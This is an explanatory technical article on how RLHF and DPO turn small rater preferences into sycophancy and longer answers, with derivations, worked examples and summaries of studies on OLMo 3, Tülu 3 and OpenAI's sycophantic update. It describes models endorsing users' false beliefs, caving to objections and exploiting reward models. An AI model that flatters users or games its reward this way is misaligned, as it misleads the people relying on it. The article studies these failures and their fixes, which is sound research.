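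Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception or personality, for example, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to list each update's known limitations. These measures help catch a bad model before release. In its first account, OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback, which would change what training rewards.

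### Raters who prefer agreement

Two years earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had found a preference for agreement in human labels. The paper analysed 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 was used to label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

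All else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The labels also rewarded truthfulness, so a truthful response that contradicted the user gained for being truthful but lost for disagreeing.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and scored possible replies with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers made the same kind of mistake as the reward model. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions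 got harder. The test was severe because Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such misattributions more often and more often slanted its feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute.

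Other datasets have a related bias. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses had significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this. In ChatGPT, thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

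### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much a given preference for agreement changes behaviour. Let g be any measurable trait of a response and write t for 1/beta, so that a larger t means stronger optimisation. The average of g under the optimal policy is

average of g = Σ reference(y) × g(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Σ reference(y) × exp(t × r(y))

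Differentiating the numerator with respect to t brings down a factor of r, which gives the average of g × r. Differentiating the denominator subtracts the average of g times the average of r. The result is

d(average of g)/dt = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r) = Cov(g, r)

As optimisation strengthens, the average of any trait g changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward r under the policy at the current value of beta. At t = 0, that policy is the reference model. Shapira and colleagues also show that the total change is exactly the covariance between g and exp(r/beta) divided by the average of exp(r/beta), both under the reference model.

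For a trait that a response either has or lacks, its covariance with reward is p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the share of responses with the trait and the gap is how much higher their average reward is. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. Raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward that fits these labels perfectly scores agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Agreement therefore initially rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.405, or about 6.5 percentage points, per unit of 1/beta.

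Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 60:40, and the reward model fits that preference without error, giving all agreeing responses one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 raised to the power 1/beta. The policy agrees 27% of the time at beta = 1, 36% at beta = 0.5 and 94% at beta = 0.1. Since the reward model has no fitting error, this increase comes from optimisation alone. A reference model that agreed only once in 1,000 responses would be much safer, but training at beta = 0.1 would still raise its agreement rate to 5%.

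Optimisation can make a type of response more common even when its average reward is lower, if a few responses of that type score very highly. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 1% score 5. Agreement then has the lower average reward, and weak optimisation (beta = 10) reduces the share of agreeing responses from 20% to 19.8%. Under stronger optimisation (beta = 1), the few high-scoring responses raise that share to 36%.

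The formula also fits OpenAI's explanation of how one signal weakened another. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with agreement is the same weighted sum of their covariances. OpenAI has not published the real values, but suppose the primary signal has a covariance of −0.06 with agreement and the thumbs signal has +0.10. Training on the primary signal alone makes the model less agreeable. With half the weight on each, the covariance is +0.02, so training makes the model more agreeable even though the primary signal still penalises agreement.

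To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

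They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with the user. In the 60:40 example, the penalty would be 0.405. Applying it requires a detector that reliably identifies agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Sycophancy after training without a reward model

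DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the reward that best explains the preference pairs. In the 60:40 example, a policy that DPO fitted perfectly to the raters' choices at beta = 0.1 would also agree 94% of the time. Experiments confirm that direct preference methods can produce sycophancy, although the cause is not always a visible preference for agreement.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected with phrases such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time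 after DPO.

In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one writes the rejected response. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Six other direct methods, including IPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses had less than half the effect.

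The pairs don't appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and a language model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found almost no sign of sycophancy in the data, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced the policy's sycophancy only slightly. The policy seems to learn a general difference between the two source models, including how they react to objections, which the pairs rarely contain, so checking the labels for flattery would not have revealed the problem.

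In Tülu 3, another open model, DPO's effect on sycophancy also depends on the preference pairs. The original DPO stage, which used responses from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the large and small Qwen3 models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training has a smaller role in sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller SmolLM3 after each training stage. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

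| Test | OLMo 3 7B, before and after DPO | Tülu 3 8B, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Short objections to a correct answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12% → 32% | slight fall |
| Increasingly forceful rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with a user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Personal advice and moral dilemmas (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

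Much of the conflict over OLMo 3 may come from differences between the tests. A rebuttal with reasons and citations sways most models, which leaves less room for DPO to increase sycophancy, whereas a bare objection swayed the fine-tuned model only 12% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of sycophancy matters too. Models already defer to a claim in the prompt after pretraining, but the tendency to abandon correct answers under a bare objection emerges mostly during supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced this second behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

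Yang and colleagues' finding does not fully rule out preference labels as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from other companies' models that had already gone through preference training, so rater bias could have entered then. Preference training for all three models also used direct methods, so the study can't show whether an explicit reward model would have made them more sycophantic.

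### DPO on pairs built to reduce sycophancy

Direct methods can also train models to resist users if the preference pairs favour resistance. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO on such pairs and cut sycophancy by 93% in Mistral-7B and by 46% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT. The models' internal signal for distinguishing false statements from true ones hardly changed, which suggests that training altered how they responded to a user's error more than their ability to recognise it.

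Teaching a model when to agree is harder than teaching it to always criticize. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on two kinds of request. On requests where the desired response was always critical, the model endorsed the user's action in only 8.4% of test cases. On open-ended advice, where endorsement is sometimes right, it still endorsed the user's action 89.4% of the time, even though training had improved its fit to the preference pairs. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that pairs that always reward resistance can also make a model less able to change its answer when a user gives it good reason to.

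### What OpenAI's account cannot settle

OpenAI has not explained how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward, how much weight that reward had, or how the model would have behaved without it. Users may really have given more thumbs-up to agreeable answers, which would be label bias. Alternatively, a learned scorer may have overestimated how much users liked agreement, or extrapolated badly to kinds of flattery that few users had rated. Either would be a fitting error, which dropping the reward model might remove.

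The A/B tests suggest that label bias was at least part of the cause. They measured how people responded to the finished model, without using a learned reward model, and people seemed to like it. If the policy had only exploited a reward model's mistakes, users should have liked it less. But the results covered all kinds of conversation, and users may have liked the update for reasons unrelated to its tendency to agree with them.

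OpenAI could separate the two causes by comparing the scorer's predictions with the ratings users gave to sycophantic answers. It could also train a model on the same ratings with KTO, a direct method that learns from single good-or-bad labels instead of pairs. KTO was one of the six methods that matched or exceeded DPO's sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiment, so a model trained with it would probably still learn any preference for agreement in the ratings. KTO training would also lack anything like the primary reward signal, which, according to OpenAI, had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened it.

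## Direct preference optimization: what it removes and what it keeps

DPO needs no separate reward model because the formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the reward. RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward, which can be derived from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses. DPO adjusts the policy until the reward it implies fits people's choices, so the two methods share an optimum.

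### Solving for the reward

The derivation begins with the solution to the RLHF objective:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Developers can't compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by using reinforcement learning to approach the optimum gradually. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the log of both sides:

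log policy(y | x) = log reference(y | x) + r(x, y) / beta − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + beta × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so when this expression replaces r(A) and r(B), the two terms with Z cancel. Leaving out the prompt to save space,

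P(A preferred to B) = σ(beta × log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − beta × log(policy(B) / reference(B)))

The remaining quantities are easy to compute. A language model gives each token of a response a probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response.

The term beta × log(policy(A) / reference(A)) is the implicit reward of A. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Putting implicit rewards into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

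loss = −log σ(beta × log(policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)) − beta × log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)))

Rafailov and colleagues derived a similar loss for rankings of more than two responses.

Rafailov et al. also proved that an implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and a reward model scores them 3 and 2. At beta = 1, the normalizing term log Z is 2.62. Subtracting it from both scores gives 0.38 and −0.62, which predict the same choices because the gap is still 1. These are the implicit rewards of a policy that gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%.

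The proof does not assume that the reward is good. If a reward model could learn to favour flattery or padding, there is also a policy whose implicit reward favours them just as much, and DPO will produce that policy if it best fits the labels.

### What each training step does

At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.693. Training then changes the policy's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

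−beta × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred) × (∇ log policy(preferred) − ∇ log policy(rejected))

The term ∇ log policy gives the direction to move the parameters to make a response more likely. Each step therefore pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor with σ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.05 when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a gap of 3, and rises to 0.95 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

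Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, and the data contain both results in that proportion. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward of A is higher than that of B by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405, which is the same gap a perfectly fitted reward model would have. But if the data contain only one result for a pair, a flexible enough policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit. This problem led other researchers to develop IPO.

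As in RLHF, a given gap in implicit reward changes the policy's odds more when beta is smaller. A small bias in the labels can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, even without a reward model to exploit.

### What disappears and what remains

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | yes | yes |
| Bradley-Terry model | yes | yes |
| Reference model and beta | yes | yes |
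| Reward | a separate network's score | implicit in the policy |
| Fresh responses during training | yes | no |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | no |
| Prompts without labels | used in the last stage | not used |

A standard PPO set-up runs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which estimates how much reward a partly written response will receive once complete. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Because DPO's training data are fixed, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts.

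DPO keeps label bias because it trains on the same choices. It also still uses a single number per response, the implicit reward, to represent people who disagree with each other. The reference model remains influential too. In the ideal recipe, it generates the responses that people compare. Rafailov and colleagues expected most developers to reuse public datasets instead, whose responses often come from a model those developers can't access. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch with the model that generated the data.

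DPO still has fitting error, but in a different form. In RLHF, the reward model generalises from the labels to new responses, and training then searches for responses that this model scores highly. DPO has no such search, but its policy still has to generalise from a limited set of pairs, because changing its parameters to favour one response also changes the probability of many others, including responses that no rater has seen.

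### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the experiment that came closest to testing the mathematics, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring more positive text higher, and also labelled the preference pairs. The researchers did 22 training runs across the methods they compared, varying how far each method let the policy move from the reference model. They measured the average true reward and the KL divergence after every 100 steps.

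DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, which was the true reward. The second version of PPO had no reward-model errors to exploit, so DPO must have beaten it by optimising the shared objective more effectively. The experiment is good evidence that PPO, as the researchers ran it, fell well short of the optimum, but it provides little evidence about reward-model bias.

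The summarisation experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their summaries with summaries written by people and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned DPO's beta, so DPO might have done better still.

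Human raters also preferred DPO, choosing its summary in 58% of the 272 judgements that compared the two methods directly. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so DPO's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. GPT-4's choices depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. An automatic judge can thus have a length bias even when the method it evaluates has no reward model.

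Rafailov and colleagues then tested both summarisation policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. They described this as initial evidence that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies, and called for a more comprehensive study.

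#### A weak baseline in dialogue

The dialogue experiment offered no real comparison with PPO. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For PPO they used a public 6-billion-parameter Pythia model that others had trained on the same data, but they found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used best-of-n sampling with 128 responses as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or exceeded it, and was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred responses in the dataset.

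A PPO model that can't beat a smaller base model was probably poorly trained, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed or reversed the gap. Xu, Fu and colleagues revisited the comparison in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), noting that methods without a reward model often led academic benchmarks, while products such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and algorithms like PPO.

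Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reports that its author's team went past the 6-billion-parameter limit by successfully training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO, which intensified the debate over whether preference training needs reinforcement learning. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, DPO variants were the exciting thing to work on in 2024, and reinforcement learning took their place in 2025.

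### From a simpler method to a cure for bias

In their original, practical argument for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues attributed some of RLHF's instability to the term with Z. Leaving that term out doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can make reinforcement learning updates very noisy. Developers can estimate the term with a value network, which is hard to train, or subtract the score of a human-written answer as a crude estimate. DPO's implicit reward needs no such correction.

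Later introductions often give the same reasons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. In the RLHF Book's lecture, the promised advantages are no separate reward model, no reinforcement learning loop and only one loss to minimise. None of these reasons is that the model's answers will be less biased.

Rafailov and colleagues did not claim to have solved over-optimisation. In their dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate dropped slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was over-optimisation. Some of them returned to the question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

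*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that a main AI system would exploit weaknesses in the helper systems that train it. It rated this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning. In an online discussion of the essay, within months of DPO's introduction, one reader argued that DPO should fully resolve the concern because it never optimises a policy against a reward model.

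Adam Gleave of FAR.AI expected DPO to give the policy similar incentives to RLHF because it starts from the same objective. Gleave suspected, without much confidence, that DPO had made reward hacking implicit instead of eliminating it, and that a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments could test this.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the optimistic view most directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They write that DPO avoids reward over-optimisation because it does not use a reward model during training, and they say this is why it outperformed PPO in their experiments. DPO's answers won 62% of comparisons with PPO's.

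Dai and colleagues use "reward over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model overestimates new responses that the policy finds by exploring. DPO has no reward model and does no exploration, so it avoids this problem almost by definition. The resulting policy may still be biased. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can over-optimise in a different way, by overfitting its training pairs, and they cite Xu and colleagues' finding that it can favour responses unlike those in the data.

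Another possible explanation for PPO's poor results is that their standard PPO baseline had no KL penalty, whereas the DPO loss has one built in through beta and the reference model. The best method in their experiments, BSPO, keeps the reward model. It assigns a very low value to any token that would be highly improbable at that point in the preference data, which discourages the policy from writing text that the reward model can't score reliably. DPO won only 26% of comparisons with BSPO.

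In one of their PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold reward on 76% of comparisons when the responses contained only tokens that the data supported, and on 58% when they contained other tokens. Two further runs gave similar results. So most of the damage in these experiments came from optimising the policy towards responses for which the reward model had no data. Dropping the reward model was one way to prevent this, but keeping the policy away from such responses worked better.

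### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but only under ideal conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be enough labels to estimate how often each response wins. The comparisons must also connect all the responses to a prompt. If some pairs compare A with B and others compare C with D, the labels do not determine the difference in reward between A and C, and the two methods may assign it different values. Training must also reach the optimum, and the networks must be flexible enough to represent it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF and DPO have the same ideal performance if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the corresponding optimum.

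Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. In their view the methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log(reference(preferred) / reference(rejected)) > −(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / beta

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward, so that the optimal policy still favours that response. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then have fundamentally different objectives, and that DPO merely improves on the reference model.

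#### A rare answer that most people prefer

Suppose a reference model gives answer A with probability 0.01 and answer B with probability 0.99, while people prefer A 60% of the time. The true reward gap is then 0.405. At beta = 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is −4.05. The left-hand side is log(0.01 / 0.99), or −4.60, so the condition fails.

RLHF multiplies the reference model's odds of A by exp(4.05), about 58:

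odds of A = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

This corresponds to a probability of about 37%. DPO reaches its minimum when its predicted preference for A equals 60%:

σ(0.1 × (log odds of A under the policy + 4.60)) = 0.6

The sum in the inner brackets must therefore be 4.05, so the log odds are −0.54 and the odds are 0.58. DPO also gives A about 37% of the time.

The methods agree even though the condition fails, because the derivation does not assume that the policy favours the preferred answer. It requires only that the gap in reward equal beta times the change in log odds, which holds for any reference model. The equivalence therefore does not need the extra condition when preference probabilities are exact and optimisation is complete. The condition determines whether the shared optimum puts people's preferred answer first. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also favours the rejected response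 in such cases, and regard this as the correct trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty.

Their analysis shows that a model trained with DPO can reach a low loss and rank answers correctly by implicit reward without usually giving the answer people prefer. In this example, the average loss falls from 0.693 to its minimum of 0.673, and the implicit reward ranks A above B, as most people do, but the policy still gives B 63% of the time. The outcome depends heavily on beta. Both methods would give A only 1.5% of the time at beta = 1, and 97% at beta = 0.05.

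Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO can get stuck before both answers become equally likely, because its updates weaken along the way. The size of this effect also depends on beta. On pairs where A is the preferred answer, the gradient weight starts at 0.5. By the time the answers are equally likely, it has fallen to 0.39 if beta is 0.1, which hardly slows training, but to 0.01 if beta is 1.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a margin to the loss, so the policy has to move further towards the preferred response. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with CPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of realistic user requests, the model's win rate rose from 19.2% to 28.9% with DPO and to 32.6% with CPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, DPO scored 25.1% and CPO 26.6%.

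With a large enough margin, CPO guarantees that its optimal policy ranks the response labelled as better first, even if people prefer it only slightly. This is useful when the labels are right, but if raters lean towards flattery, the policy would favour flattery even when the reference model strongly favoured an honest answer.

#### Policies that can't represent the optimum

The condition about flexible networks is harder to meet. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, and changing them to suit one answer affects others. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk by Aditya Gopalan, explains that the equivalence then no longer holds. DPO can reverse the order of the policy's preferences or make the policy score lower on the true reward than the model it started from. Whether this happens depends on which pairs are in the data, and there is no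 general way to predict it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −4. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, so its average reward is −1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, t, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to 1, eᵗ and e²ᵗ. Raising t makes B more likely than A, which is desirable, but it makes C, the worst answer, more likely still.

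Suppose beta is 1, 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10% are between A and C. Even with unlimited labels from honest raters, the DPO loss is lowest at t = 0.35, where the policy produces C 45% of the time and its average reward falls to about −1.5. This happens because the many comparisons in which B beats A outweigh the few in which C loses badly to A.

An explicit reward model with a separate score for each answer could learn all three rewards exactly from the same labels. The best policy of this form under the RLHF objective has t close to −1 and gives C only 9% of the time. DPO would also lower t if fewer than about 81% of the comparisons were between A and B. RLHF does better here because its reward model can represent preferences that the policy can't, and because it then weights each answer by how often the policy would give it. DPO instead weights each pair by how often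 it appears in the data. RLHF's advantage would shrink or disappear if the reward model were too limited or badly fitted.

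## Length bias with and without a separate reward model

Since RLHF and DPO share an optimum under ideal conditions, a preference in the labels should reach the policy through either method. Answer length is a good test of this because it is easy to count in tokens, and researchers have measured it after both kinds of training. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so the reward is biased only when it rises more with length than usefulness does.

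### Longer answers after RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, with labels based on votes. RLCD contains dialogue responses that a language model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

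Answers grew longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
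| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The share for Stack may be higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO began.

The length-only reward ignored content. It was 1 − |length / target − 1|, so with the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, any answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward model. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens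 and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this difference by forcing the policy to lengthen its answers with descriptive text instead of repetition.

The labels favoured length only mildly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched 56% of the WebGPT labels, 60% of Stack's and 63% of RLCD's. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. On most training pairs, the reward models gave the two responses nearly equal scores. Where the scores differed widely, the longer response usually had the higher score, whether or not that matched the label. This looks like fitting error on top of label bias, with the networks relying on a feature that was easy to learn and missing harder ones.

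### Longer answers after DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the same effect without a reward model. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and they grew longer as beta got smaller.

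Much of that extra length did little to improve the answers. The researchers also trained policies with a length penalty, and some of these matched the average length of unpenalised policies trained at beta = 0.5. At equal length, the penalised policies had higher win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias toward longer ones should have lowered the penalised policies' win rates where they wrote less.

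Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, and its win rate peaked during that period. Further training increased only length and KL divergence. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving over two passes and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long.

Park and colleagues then measured how the implicit reward depended on length. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation on responses generated by the trained policy. A check on the preference data alone would therefore have missed the dependence. This is the same coverage problem, even though the method has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

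### How a length gap enters the gradient

Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is its implicit reward:

implicit reward = beta × Σ log(policy(token) / reference(token))

Suppose beta is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.04 and of every token in the rejected response by 0.02. If both responses have 150 tokens, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the gap is 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6. If those lengths are swapped, the gap is 0.1 × (4 − 4) = 0. The improvement per token is the same in all three cases, but DPO treats the pair as partly learned in the first, well learned in the second and not learned at all in the third.

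In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes DPO dependent on length in a way that explicit reward models, which output a single number, are not. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each set. Its average score on five benchmarks, initially 49.7, rose to 51.0 with longer preferred responses and fell to 40.6 with shorter ones.

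Lu and colleagues' correction, SamPO, computes the implicit rewards from an equal number of randomly sampled tokens in each response. With SamPO, the model trained on shorter preferred responses scored 49.7. Since the training pairs were the same, most of the collapse must have come from how DPO handled them. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and its correction shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

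A simple model shows how the sum makes a policy write more. Suppose a policy ends its answer after each token with probability q, whatever it has written so far. An answer of n tokens then involves n − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop, which contribute (n − 1) log(1 − q) + log q to its log-probability. Between the preferred and rejected answers, the difference in this contribution is

(preferred length − rejected length) × log(1 − q)

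The gradient therefore pushes log(1 − q) in proportion to the length gap. With the initial weight of 0.5 and beta = 0.1, the push is upward with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and equally strong downward when it is 100 tokens shorter. The average gap in the dialogue data is 3.9 tokens, so the net push towards continuing is small.

Even this small bias can make answers much longer. Lengths in the dialogue data have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, an average gap of 3.9 tokens means that each extra token raises the log-odds of winning by roughly 0.0007. An answer 100 tokens longer would then win only 51.7% of the time. But the optimal policy multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(0.0007 × n / beta). If the reference model's answers average 78 tokens, the new average is 87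 tokens at beta = 0.5 and 170 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.05 there is no finite average, and answers would continue until they reached a limit set by the developer.

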